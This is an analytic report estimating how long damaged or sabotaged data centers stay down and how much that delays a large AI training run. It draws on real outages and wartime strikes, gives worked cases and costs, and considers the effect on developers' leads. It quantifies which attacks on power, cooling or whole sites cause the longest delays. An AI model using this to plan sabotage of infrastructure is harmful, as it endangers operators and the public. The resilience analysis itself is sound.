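The case for spare facility equipment is stronger because one part can idle so many accelerators. If a $20 million set of reserve equipment cut a 180-day outage of the whole cluster to 30 days, it would avoid 150 days of idle accelerators, worth about $670 million at the owner's cost. Buying it would make financial sense if the chance of such an outage during the equipment's life were above about 3%. The $20 million is an assumption, but even at five times that price, a chance of about 15% would be enough.

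## How long damaged data centers have stayed down

Most detailed accounts of data center failures come from cloud companies, which rent computing to many customers. These companies restored nearly all service within two days when their equipment survived. Some sites where strikes caused fire and water damage were still down more than six months later.

Cloud companies group their data centers into regions and divide each region into zones that are supposed to fail separately. They usually count an outage as lasting until almost every customer's machines work again, so their figures can overstate how long a training run would have to wait.

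### A power failure that broke nothing on site

At 6:53 a.m. on October 20, 2026, an underground cable failed outside a Google data center in London. The site has two main grid supplies, but one was out of service for repairs. According to Google Cloud (2026), the same configuration error in both generator controllers kept the backup generators from starting. Batteries ran the servers until 7:00, when the whole zone lost power.

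Staff switched to a standby grid supply, and power returned to the data halls at 8:20 a.m. after 80 minutes off. The network came back at 8:45, but the storage devices had stopped without warning and needed hours to recover. Engineers delayed restarting other services to avoid making the storage problem worse. They began accepting customers' work again at 11:45, and 99.5% of customers' virtual machines were running by 1:08 p.m., almost five hours after power returned.

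The same event would set a training run back by about a quarter of a full-cluster day, plus the work since its last checkpoint. The restart falls within the 1.5 to 13 hours seen at research computing centers. A developer might restart faster than Google, which had to protect every customer's disks, but a synchronous run needs nearly all its servers. If 0.5% of a 12,500-server cluster were still unavailable, about 62 servers would be missing, more than twice the 18 to 26 warm standbys that ByteDance's method would provide.

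Repairing the cable took much longer. The utility did not locate the fault until October 26 and expected to finish the repair by November 13, 24 days after the failure. Google's customers did not have to wait for the repair because the site had another supply. A site with no other supply and no working generators might have lost most of those 24 days, although a utility would probably work faster if a large customer had no power at all.

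Google Cloud reports that some customers tried to move to other zones but failed, because neighboring zones lacked capacity or because of trouble copying the underlying storage. Most of these cloud customers need far fewer machines than a frontier training run.

Other power failures have lasted longer even without serious hardware damage, including Harvard's 41-hour outage at Holyoke.

### Cooling failures

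Cooling failed at a Google data center in the Netherlands on July 15, 2026, after a three-millisecond voltage drop. The chillers shut down because their water pumps did not restart, and construction work had put the second cooling system out of use. About two hours later the data hall reached 44 °C, above the safe limit for the machines, and Google shut down everything it could still reach.

Google Cloud (2026) reports a total interruption of 14 hours and 55 minutes, although cooling was fully back 4 hours and 41 minutes after the voltage drop. Once the hall had cooled, the storage service took less than three hours to recover, a service for virtual machines took about five and a half, and a service that rents whole servers took more than ten, although the outage affected only nine of that last service's customers. Staff didn't start rebooting those customers' servers until more than two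 hours after cooling returned, and took another seven hours to get to the last one. Google plans to make more staff available during similar major events, so a shortage of people may have mattered more than the number of machines.

Google reported no lasting damage to the servers. The hall had warmed slowly enough for staff to shut many of them down in an orderly way. The Dutch servers kept working for two hours. A training run on liquid-cooled accelerators would have lost that time too, because the accelerators can overheat within seconds.

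A similar failure at a Microsoft data center in Sydney in August 2023 did damage hardware. A dip in grid voltage stopped the chillers for two data halls. Staff spent two and a half hours trying to restart five chillers, then decided to shut down the equipment in both halls, according to Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). WattClarity (2023) reports that only three people were on site to handle the five chillers and two backup units.

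DCD's *Staffing levels* reports that in Microsoft's Azure outage in Sydney, the chillers were running again three and a half hours after the voltage dip, and all the equipment had power after six and a half hours. Nearly all the affected database servers were back after about 12 hours. But some services stayed offline for up to 46 hours, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*.

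Damaged storage caused much of the difference. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that every copy of some customers' data went offline because heat had ruined components in some storage servers and staff had shut down others. WattClarity quotes Microsoft's finding that the damaged hardware "required extensive troubleshooting".

A developer with an intact checkpoint elsewhere could ignore most of that repair work, so the 12-hour figure is a better estimate of the delay to its run. If the newest checkpoint were on the damaged drives, the developer could wait for the repair or go back to an older copy. Waiting from hour 12 to hour 46 would add 34 hours. With one off-site copy a day, going back would mean repeating about 12 hours of work on average, plus the time the copy had taken to transfer.

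One of Google's London data centers lost cooling during the heatwave of July 2022, when several redundant cooling systems failed at once. Engineers tried unsuccessfully to fix the problem during the day, and the temperature outside stayed above 35 °C well into the evening. They shut the zone down at 6 p.m., according to ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*. TechRadar's *Google says it shut down a key data center* reports a total impact of 18 hours and 23 minutes. Google added to the disruption by mistakenly routing internal traffic away from all three zones in the region instead of just one. Backup cooling units add less protection if the same weather can disable them all.

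These buildings were general cloud data centers. The closest case at a frontier training site is the winter outage at Abilene, which lasted days, longer than the cloud outages. It is more relevant to a large run, but no published timeline separates repair time from restart time.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain caused far longer outages. The first strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Amazon designs its zones to back one another up, but InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain eventually spanned several zones and was more than that design could withstand.

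Amazon's estimates of the repair time grew as it learned more. On March 2, the day after the first strikes, it expected to need "at least a day" to restore power and connections. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* reports that Amazon then stopped giving a timeline. By the end of April, it expected repairs to take several months. On September 15, 198 days after the first strikes, it announced that it could not restore data and resources held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones.

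Amazon is replacing the affected equipment and has promised an update on restoring service "in the coming months", according to Haranas in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE cannot be restarted. Recovery in the other two UAE zones was also unfinished in mid-September. The final length of the outage is therefore unknown, but it will be at least 198 days for the worst-hit sites.

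Several things slowed repairs. At one UAE site, the fire department cut off grid and generator power while it fought the fire, and Amazon then had to wait for permission to restore it, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from fire suppression damaged more equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026) adds that cooling systems failed mechanically, that Bahrain was attacked again a few weeks after the first attack, and that the last reported strike came in early April. Even during the truce that followed, starting repairs was risky because the fighting could resume, and a chip shortage could make replacement parts hard to get.

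Sabotage limited to power or cooling equipment would leave most of the accelerators and drives intact. Amazon's experience is a guide to such an attack only if the attack causes a serious fire or flood, or if the developer cannot safely send in repair crews. Some of the same delays could still occur after a smaller attack, because investigators or firefighters may control the site for some time and replacement parts may be scarce.

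Most of Amazon's customers resumed operations in other regions before the sites recovered, by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible, according to a company statement quoted by Haranas. Their setback was the time it took to move, which for many must have been far shorter than the outage. A developer with an off-site checkpoint could also move its training run if it found enough accelerators. For a run on 100,000 accelerators, it would probably have to stop other work or accept a smaller cluster.

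### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex. A strike on October 8 started a fire at Sasovo and halted the whole site. A strike on October 9 disabled several modules of the data center at Kaluga, and one on October 11 shut down a site near Vladimir.

The strikes on Yandex's data centers were closer to an attack on an AI training site than the strikes on Amazon's. Sasovo houses two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training neural networks, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026), and the third is in Vladimir. The most powerful of them ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and has since dropped to between 101st and 200th. The condition of all three was still uncertain on October 12, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data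 centers* (2026). The strikes therefore do not yet show how many accelerators survive such an attack, or how long a training cluster takes to return to service.

After the second strike, Yandex said it was "very difficult" to give a timeline for restoring equipment, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* (2026) forecasts in its headline that full recovery will probably take months. That forecast was made a day after the last strike, and it deserves little weight given what happened to Amazon's early estimate.

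The strikes show how a company's spare capacity runs out. After the first one, Yandex moved work to its other sites but warned that customers might be unable to start new machines. Connectivity on its network fell to about 70% of normal, as Antoniuk reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). Yandex had practiced for the loss of a single site by regularly switching one off and having the other five carry its work, but the strikes left two sites fully down and a third partly disabled. After the third strike, its cloud service went into emergency mode, which an analyst interviewed by a Russian news site took to mean that it had no spare capacity left. Yandex advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors.

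Each additional strike can therefore disrupt more work than the last. Suppose a company has six equal sites, each 80% busy, so its work needs the capacity of 4.8 sites. It can lose one site and still do all its work. If it loses two, it is 17% short of the capacity it needs, and if it loses three, 38%. A company in that position would probably postpone training before it cut off payments or other services that customers use every day, so a training run could stop even at a site that was not attacked.

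Repeated strikes were common elsewhere too. Between September 23 and October 8, Russian forces damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight companies in Ukraine, and attacked some of them more than once. In a war, a repair estimate that assumes a single attack can be far too short, because another strike may undo the repairs or keep crews away. Covert sabotage in peacetime is less likely to recur this quickly, since the operator can search the site and tighten its security.

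### Which outages become public

The published cases overrepresent long outages among power and cooling failures. Operators have little reason to write about a failure that their backups handled. In the Dutch incident, half of the electrical system switched to backup power without interruption, which would never have led to a public report on its own. Among the outages that do become public, the long ones get the most coverage.

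This affects estimates of how often outages happen more than estimates of how long they last, because anyone estimating the effect of successful sabotage already assumes that the backups failed, as they did in all these cases. But the sample probably leaves out many outages of an hour or two, so its averages are likely too high. The figures for the wartime strikes are instead too low, because the worst-hit sites are still down.

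Statistics on how often incidents occur don't show how long data centers stay down. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* (2026) draws on a database called the Energy Incident Register. A doubling in incidents doesn't necessarily mean that individual sites have become less reliable, because the industry has also grown quickly. Estimating the chance of an outage at a given site would require knowing how many data centers the register covers and how many of the incidents stopped computing.

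### Typical durations by kind of damage

Times in the table run from the initial failure or strike, with two exceptions. The London figures for 2026 start when the servers lost power, and the longest service times are the operators' own totals.

| Damage | Case | Partial recovery | Full or nearly full service | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on site | Google, London, 2026 | Power after 80 minutes | 6 hours | Storage recovery after a sudden stop |
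| Minor | Harvard's cluster, Holyoke | – | 41 hours | Finding the generator fault, then a staged restart |
| None reported, after overheating | Google, Netherlands, 2026 | Cooling after 4.7 hours | 15 hours | Restarting servers, with few staff |
| Several cooling systems failed | Google, London, 2022 | – | 18 hours | Cooling repair in extreme heat |
| Storage damaged by heat | Microsoft, Sydney, 2023 | Most database servers after 12 hours | Up to 46 hours | Too few staff, then diagnosing damaged storage |
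| Weather affected liquid cooling | Abilene, 2026 | – | Days for the affected buildings | Not published |
| Fire, water and structural damage | Amazon, UAE and Bahrain, 2026 | Some work in the UAE continued | Not restored after 198 days | Repeated strikes, safety, replacing equipment |
| Fire and disabled modules | Yandex, 2026 | Some work moved to other sites | Not restored after 4 days | Repeated strikes, exhausted reserves |

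Based on these cases, a power failure that breaks nothing important might take a cluster out of service for 6 to 41 hours (about 0.25 to 1.7 full-cluster days), and a cooling failure that staff can fix on site might do so for 15 to 46 hours (about 0.6 to 1.9 days). Both ranges include outage and restart time but not work lost since the last checkpoint, and they assume the whole cluster stops and returns together. They rest on only two and three cases respectively, so they are rough guides to what is typical, not limits. A frontier site with more staff on duty and practiced procedures could recover faster than the upper ends, but recovery could also take longer because the site has more equipment to restart and, after sabotage, needs an investigation.

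After serious fire, water or structural damage, an analyst should assume that the affected part of a site will be out of service for at least six months and might never reopen with its original equipment. A run that depended on that part would have to continue elsewhere or at reduced size.

Hardly any recorded cases fall between two days and six months, though many of the most important sabotage scenarios do. If an attack destroyed a large transformer or a group of chillers but caused no fire, the accelerators would survive and the length of the outage would depend on spares and delivery times. No recorded case tests the security lead's estimate of six months to a year for such a loss. Amazon's outage has lasted that long, but its sites suffered much wider damage. The closest match is the failed cable in London, which was expected to take 24 days to repair, but a standby supply kept the repair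 from delaying anyone.

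## Worked estimates for a run on 100,000 accelerators

Few recorded outages lasted between two days and six months, so estimates for that range have to come from the setback formula. The five cases below apply it to one hypothetical training run. Every input is an assumption, chosen to fit the evidence on checkpoints, restarts, damage, spares and repairs. An analyst with better figures for a particular site should use those instead.

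The run uses 100,000 accelerators and would take 90 days without an attack. It needs 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million accelerator-hours, or 2.4 million per full-cluster day. The cases share these assumptions:

- The run saves a persistent checkpoint every hour, so a sudden halt costs half an hour of work on average, or 0.02 days.
- A usable checkpoint survives, with a copy outside the site.
- Restarting the whole cluster takes 8 hours, or 0.33 days, once power and cooling are back.
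- The accelerators form 12 equal replicas, three in each of four buildings.
- Training speed is proportional to the number of accelerators taking part.
- In Cases 2, 3 and 4, the attack comes at the end of day 45, when half the work is done.

Eight hours is the upper end of what the Cori supercomputer needed after its two shutdowns. Lablup's experience with a much smaller cluster of 60 servers suggests that this is not too pessimistic. Loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average, but startup once took more than eight hours because servers were competing for access to the data. Only a third of Lablup's 12 series of automatic restart attempts succeeded, and manual recovery succeeded even less often.

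### Case 1: a four-hour blackout

The site loses power for 4 hours and nothing breaks.

4 (outage) + 0.5 (repeated work) + 8 (restart) = 12.5 hours, or 0.52 days

A 12.5-hour setback on 100,000 accelerators loses 1.25 million accelerator-hours, or 0.6% of the run. Restarting takes eight of those hours, or 64% of the loss. Halving the restart time would save four hours, which is as long as the blackout itself lasts.

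### Case 2: a cooling failure that damages chips

A cooling failure stops the run for three days while staff carry out the repair, inspection and restart, partly in parallel. The failure disables 5,000 accelerators, or 5%. The developer has 2,000 spares, and the other 3,000 replacements arrive 30 days after training resumes.

3 + 0.02 + (0.05 − 0.02) × 30 = 3.92 days

If the restart could begin only after the inspection, the total would be about 4.3 days.

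If the software needs complete replicas, one of the 12 has to stop for 30 days, and the total delay becomes 3.02 + 30/12 = 5.5 days. If the damage were spread evenly over the four buildings and staff could not move servers between them, one replica in each building would have to stop, and the total delay would be 3.02 + 30 × 4/12 = 13 days.

Replacing 3,000 accelerators may take longer than thirty days. *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (CFi.CN, June 2026), a Chinese financial news item, gave a wait of 12 to 15 months for an order of 1,000. A wait that long would change the estimate little, because the run would finish before the replacements arrived. With 45 days of work left, finishing at 97% of full speed would take 45/0.97 = 46.4 days. The total delay would be 4.4 days, or 7.1 if one replica had to stop.

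Accelerators that survive but run slowly could delay a run as much as missing ones. Damage that slowed the whole run by 1% for its last 45 days would add another 0.45 days, nearly as much as the blackout in Case 1. The delay can be far larger when nobody finds the cause. Lablup cites a study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 accelerators had slow parts, and those jobs were delayed by about 35% on average.

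### Case 3: the loss of one building in four

One building goes out of service for the rest of the run. The other three have their own power and cooling, so nine of the 12 replicas continue. The remaining 45 days of work take 45/0.75 = 60 days, so the run finishes 15 days late. The formula gives the same answer, since a quarter of the cluster is missing for 60 days.

If W is the number of days of work left and s is the share of the cluster missing until the end, the delay is

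W × s/(1 − s)

The delay is the same whether the building takes three months or three years to repair. If it returned to service after 30 days, the delay would be 7.5 days.

The 15-day estimate assumes that the nine remaining replicas can take over the data meant for the other three. Salpekar and colleagues require the run to train on every batch of data exactly once, so a replica that fails later resumes where it stopped. That works for an outage of an hour. If a building is lost for good, its replicas' data would be left over at the end unless the developer reassigned it. Salpekar and colleagues mention reshuffling the data after a failure as a possible improvement. The developer could also stop on day 90 and accept a model with an eighth less training.

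### Case 4: the loss of the whole site

All four buildings lose power or cooling for 180 days, but the accelerators survive. If the developer waits, the run falls behind by

180 + 0.02 + 0.33 = 180.4 days

Suppose instead that the run resumes after 14 days at a site with half the capacity. The 14 days include finding the site, preparing the software and data, and starting the run. The remaining 45 days of work take 90 days, so the run ends 104 days after the attack instead of 45.

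14 + 45/0.5 − 45 = 59 days

Moving saves about 121 days. If m is the number of days until the run resumes elsewhere, and c is the second site's capacity as a share of the original, the delay is

m + W × (1/c − 1)

A full-size site would cut the delay to 14 days. A quarter-size site would leave it at 149.

Waiting is the better choice only if the repair takes less than about 59 days, and the developer may not know in advance how long it will take. Early repair estimates can be far too short, as Amazon's were in the Gulf. Moving early is a useful hedge because the run can move back. If the original site returned after 30 days, a run that had spent 16 of them at half speed would be 22 days behind, plus the time for a second restart. Even a very small site helps. If the repair took 180 days, a run that used a site with a fifth of the original capacity and then moved back would be about 147 days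 late instead of 180, although finishing at the small site would take longer than waiting for the repair.

The off-site checkpoint saves 90 days in this case. Without it, a developer that moved would have to repeat the first 45 days of training at half speed, and the delay would grow from 59 days to 149. Moving would still take less time than waiting for the original site.

A cluster of about 50,000 accelerators was on the market in late November 2026, but it would not have been available within two weeks. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on the chips, which were Nvidia H200s, and that SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027. They would provide about half the capacity for a run on 100,000 H100s, but a much smaller share for a run on the same number of Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell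 chips.

Earlier in the year, such an offer would have been hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs, and CFi.CN reported in June that all on-demand capacity had sold out. By the end of November, sellers had more capacity than they could find customers for, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. An estimate for Case 4 could therefore change by months depending on the rental market.

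Existing tenants are another obstacle. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, Google and others let either side cancel with 90 days' notice. If the developer had to wait 90 days for half the capacity, the delay would be 90 + 45 = 135 days.

A site with enough accelerators may still be unsuitable. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data center to its other sites because of communication delays and mismatched chips. A developer assembling 50,000 accelerators from several places could face the same problems. Lablup's experience suggests that changing scale or chips also takes time. When the run grew from 16 servers to 60, training speed fell by 22% until engineers retuned the software, and early work with a new chip model ran into persistent compatibility problems. The 14 days are most plausible for a developer that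 already uses the same chips at the second site and has rehearsed the move.

### Case 5: a blackout every week

The blackout from Case 1 happens once a week, and each one costs 12.5 of the week's 168 hours.

12.5/168 = 7.4% of capacity

The run then takes 90/(1 − 0.074) = 97.2 days, so it finishes about 7 days late. Counting whole blackouts gives nearly the same delay, 6.8 days from 13 blackouts.

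Restarting takes up more than four of those days. If practice cut the restart to 1.5 hours, the fastest in the recorded cases, the delay would fall to about 3.3 days. The estimate excludes hardware failures from repeated shutdowns and any investigation that keeps the site off between attacks. An extra day of checks after each blackout would roughly triple the weekly loss.

### Which inputs matter most

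The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the case. For Case 4, every row except the first is for a run that moves to the second site and finishes there. The inputs with the largest effect come first.

| Input | Range | Case | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair time of the site, with no other capacity | 30 to 365 days | 4 | 30 to 365 |
| Size of the second site | Full size to a quarter | 4 | 14 to 149 |
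| Off-site checkpoint | Available or not | 4 | 59 to 149 |
| Time until the run resumes elsewhere | 7 to 90 days | 4 | 52 to 135 |
| Day of the attack | Day 80 to day 10 | 4 | 24 to 94 |
| Repair time of one building | 10 days to 60 or more | 3 | 2.5 to 15 |
| Repair, inspection and restart | 1 to 7 days | 2 | 1.9 to 7.9 |
| Accelerators out of use | 2% to 10% | 2 | 3.0 to 5.4 |
| Spares | 5% to none | 2 | 3.0 to 4.5 |
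| Replacement time for accelerators | 5 days to after the run | 2 | 3.2 to 4.4 |
| Length of the blackout | 1 to 24 hours | 1 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Time between persistent checkpoints | 33 minutes to 24 hours | 1 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Restart time | 1.5 to 13 hours | 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

Repair time and access to other capacity affect the delay most. Saving a checkpoint every 33 minutes instead of daily reduces the delay by about half a day, while the range for site repair time spans 335 days. The ranges are partly a matter of judgment, but the ranking of inputs does not depend on them much. Narrowing the site repair estimate to between 150 and 210 days would still leave 60 days of uncertainty, more than any input in Cases 1 to 3 can account for.

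The effect of repair time also depends on access to other capacity, which a table that changes one input at a time can't show. If a developer has nowhere else to go, a repair that takes 365 days instead of 180 adds 185 days to the delay. The longer repair adds no delay for a developer that can move to a half-size site after 14 days, because the run finishes 104 days after the attack either way. An analyst with limited time should therefore find out where else the run could go, how soon and at what size before refining the repair estimate.

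The small terms matter when halts are frequent, because each halt adds them again. With a blackout every week, saving once a day instead of once an hour would raise the delay from about 7 days to 15.

### What the lost hours cost

The usual price for an accelerator-hour is its rental price. Quotes vary between providers, so analysts combine them into indexes. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, for example, describes a weighted average of prices from clouds, marketplaces and brokers, supplemented by surveys of contract prices.

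The table below compares three recent sets of prices. The posted prices are those of the cloud provider Nebius from October 1, reported in TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The market prices for November 28 come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and SpaceX's asking prices come from Parekh. The B200 and B300 are both Blackwell chips.

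| Accelerator | Nebius | Market price | SpaceX | 100,000 idle for one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $4.50 | $2.95 | – | $0.3 to $0.45 million |
| H200 | $5.40 | $6.88 | About $5 | $0.5 to $0.7 million |
| B200 | $8.50 | $9.52 | $10 to $12 | $0.85 to $1.2 million |
| B300 | $9.50 | $10.85 | $10 to $12 | $0.95 to $1.2 million |

At about $10 per hour for each Blackwell chip, 100,000 idle accelerators cost $1 million an hour, or $24 million a day. SpaceX's price is for smaller clusters, but Parekh reports that large customers such as Anthropic and Google already pay about the same.

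| Case | Delay in days | Accelerator-hours lost | Cost at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blackout | 0.5 | 1.25 million | $12.5 million |
| 2. Cooling failure | 3.9 | 9.4 million | $94 million |
| 2. The same, with one replica stopped | 5.5 | 13 million | $132 million |
| 3. One building lost | 15 | 36 million | $360 million |
| 4. Whole site lost, waiting | 180 | 433 million | $4.3 billion |
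| 4. Whole site lost, moving | 59 | 432 million | $4.3 billion, plus rent elsewhere |
| 5. Weekly blackouts | About 7 | 16 million | $163 million |

Moving the run in Case 4 costs more than waiting because the damaged site stays idle for 180 days either way, and finishing at the second site takes another 50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million accelerator-hours. Renting those hours would cost $540 million at SpaceX's H200 price, or about $1.1 billion at $10 an hour. The developer would get its model 121 days sooner, at $4.5 million to $9 million per day saved.

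Any such cost figure needs a date because accelerator rents change quickly. According to Parekh, rents for the B200 rose 48% between late August and late November, while those for the B300 fell 24% from their mid-October level. CFi.CN put the B200 at $5.10 in June, a price that would have halved the cost of Case 1 but left the delay the same.

The rental price fits a developer that has to replace the lost hours or could have rented them out. For a developer that owns its hardware and loses the use of it, SemiAnalysis' estimate of $1.86 an hour for the largest owners of GB200s fits better, and Case 1 then costs about $2.3 million. Neither price measures lost revenue. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose over the year while the prices AI companies charge for their models' output fell sharply.

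### Common errors

If the blackout in Case 1 came at the end of day 45, the run would already have used 108 million accelerator-hours. On average, the latest checkpoint would preserve all but the last half hour of work. Counting the whole run as lost would therefore overstate the loss by a factor of 86, unless the attack also destroyed every checkpoint.

Ignoring the restart understates the loss. Counting only the four hours without power would give a third of the true loss in Case 1, and a delay of about 2 days instead of 7 in Case 5. The omission would hardly matter in Case 4, where the developer waits 180 days.

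Treating chip failures as independent makes large simultaneous losses look almost impossible, so a small stock of spares seems sufficient. It can also overstate how many servers are damaged. In Case 2, independent failures would leave roughly 4,200 of the 12,500 servers with at least one broken accelerator, while a leak that ruined whole servers would affect only 625. Even ordinary failures cluster, as five of the ten accelerator failures that Lablup traced to a particular server occurred on just two of its 63 servers.

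An outage wastes only the share of a data center's life that it takes up. If a $2 billion site lasts five years, losing 180 days wastes about 10% of its value, or $200 million. Some estimates instead multiply the site's value by its downtime, which overstates the loss. Neither method measures how long a training run is delayed. SpaceX, for example, rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin. A month without power there could put that rent at risk for SpaceX, but any delayed training run would be Anthropic's.

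## From a delayed run to a lost lead

A training run that finishes 15 days late may not put its developer 15 days behind. A leading developer uses most of its computing capacity for other work, much of it at other sites, and factors besides training can delay a release. The developer's lead also depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Final training runs, the ones that produce released models, take up a small part of the R&D half. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts them at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 12.3% at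 Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released.

These are shares of spending. Experiments leave hardware idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation.

If R&D takes half of OpenAI's compute and final runs take 10% of that half, final runs use about 5% of the company's compute over a year. A single 90-day run that used the whole year's share would occupy about 20% of the company's capacity while it lasted. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years, but it suggests that most of a developer's accelerators are used for other work even at the height of a large run.

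### How much sits at the largest site

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each leading developer used at the end of 2025, and the 2026 capacity of a large site associated with that developer, from Epoch AI's data on individual sites. Both are in millions of H100 equivalents.

| Developer | All sites, end of 2025 (90% range) | One large site, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | Abilene, 1.02 |
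| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | – |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | New Carlisle, 0.82 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | Prometheus, 0.77 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | Colossus 2, 1.48 |

Dividing one column by the other would be misleading, because the developers' totals have grown a great deal since 2025. Abilene held roughly 15% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's total triples or quadruples during 2026, Abilene at its present size will hold about 15% to 20%. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If its capacity grows as fast, New Carlisle will hold about 17% of that capacity.

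SpaceXAI is probably more concentrated. Colossus 2 alone now has more than twice the total capacity the company used at the end of 2025, although SpaceX rents some of its capacity to other developers.

### How far apart the leading developers are

The most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Among the leading closed developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the closest rivals are probably less than four months apart, because their order can change within a quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' for a time in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's Astra impressed users.

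Release dates are also an imperfect guide to which laboratory is ahead internally. OpenAI had concluded by August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, about four weeks before the public could use it.

A lead of one to four months is long compared with most of the delays in the worked cases. The half-day lost to a blackout would hardly affect it. The 15-day delay from losing one building in four would use up half of a one-month lead. The 59-day delay from losing a whole site would eliminate a one-month lead and use up half of a four-month one.

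### The steps from a late run to a smaller lead

The worked cases give the run's delay, D, after any move to other hardware. Let F be the slack, meaning the number of days the run could slip without delaying the model. Let U be the days that staff win back by using the halt well, and R the delay to the nearest rival. Then

Lead lost = (D − F) − U − R

If the run slips by less than its slack, the term in brackets is zero. Suppose losing a building delays a run by 15 days, the new model's safety systems would have needed 4 of those days anyway, and staff shorten the later stages by 3 days. If the rival loses no time, the lead shrinks by 8 days.

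The schedule has slack only when something other than the run would have held up the model. A safety hold creates slack. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. A power outage at that run's site during the hold would have delayed the run only if it outlasted the hold. Testing usually doesn't create slack, because it can't finish until training does, so a late run makes the tests late too.

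Other compute can shorten D, but usually at the expense of other work. Half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equal to about 870,000 H100s. If the company lost a site with 100,000 that served a single run, and moved the run onto accelerators used for experiments, the run would take up 13% of the remaining 770,000. Over 90 days, the experiments would fall about 12 days behind. The current model would be nearly on time, but later models would be delayed, probably by less than 12 days because researchers would drop the least promising experiments first.

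Accelerators that serve customers are another reserve, but using them for training costs revenue. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity for existing subscribers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The company had no comfortable surplus of capacity, but it could limit demand.

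A developer can also buy capacity at short notice. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra, and attributed a fall in its profit margin mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. At $10 per accelerator-hour, $5 billion would buy 500 million hours, more than twice what the 90-day run in the worked cases needs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was busy or unsuitable for a large synchronous run, but a developer with enough money can outbid other users for some of it.

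Staff can keep working during a halt if they have some compute. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At $1.86 to $10 per accelerator-hour, $600 pays for 2.5 to 13 accelerators running all day. A thousand researchers spending that amount would need at most about 13,000 accelerators for their agents, which another site could probably supply. Their experiments need far more accelerators. Without them, staff can write code and analyze old results but can't test new ideas at scale, so they will recover some of the lost time, but less with each week that passes.

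Rivals may lose time as well. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so damage at a shared provider could affect both. Rivals that copy the leader's models would also have to wait for the delayed model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude to train on. It is unclear how much followers depend on such copying. MiniMax spent a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that can skip experiments. Z.ai's share, however, was close to OpenAI's.

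### OpenAI's safety pauses in 2026

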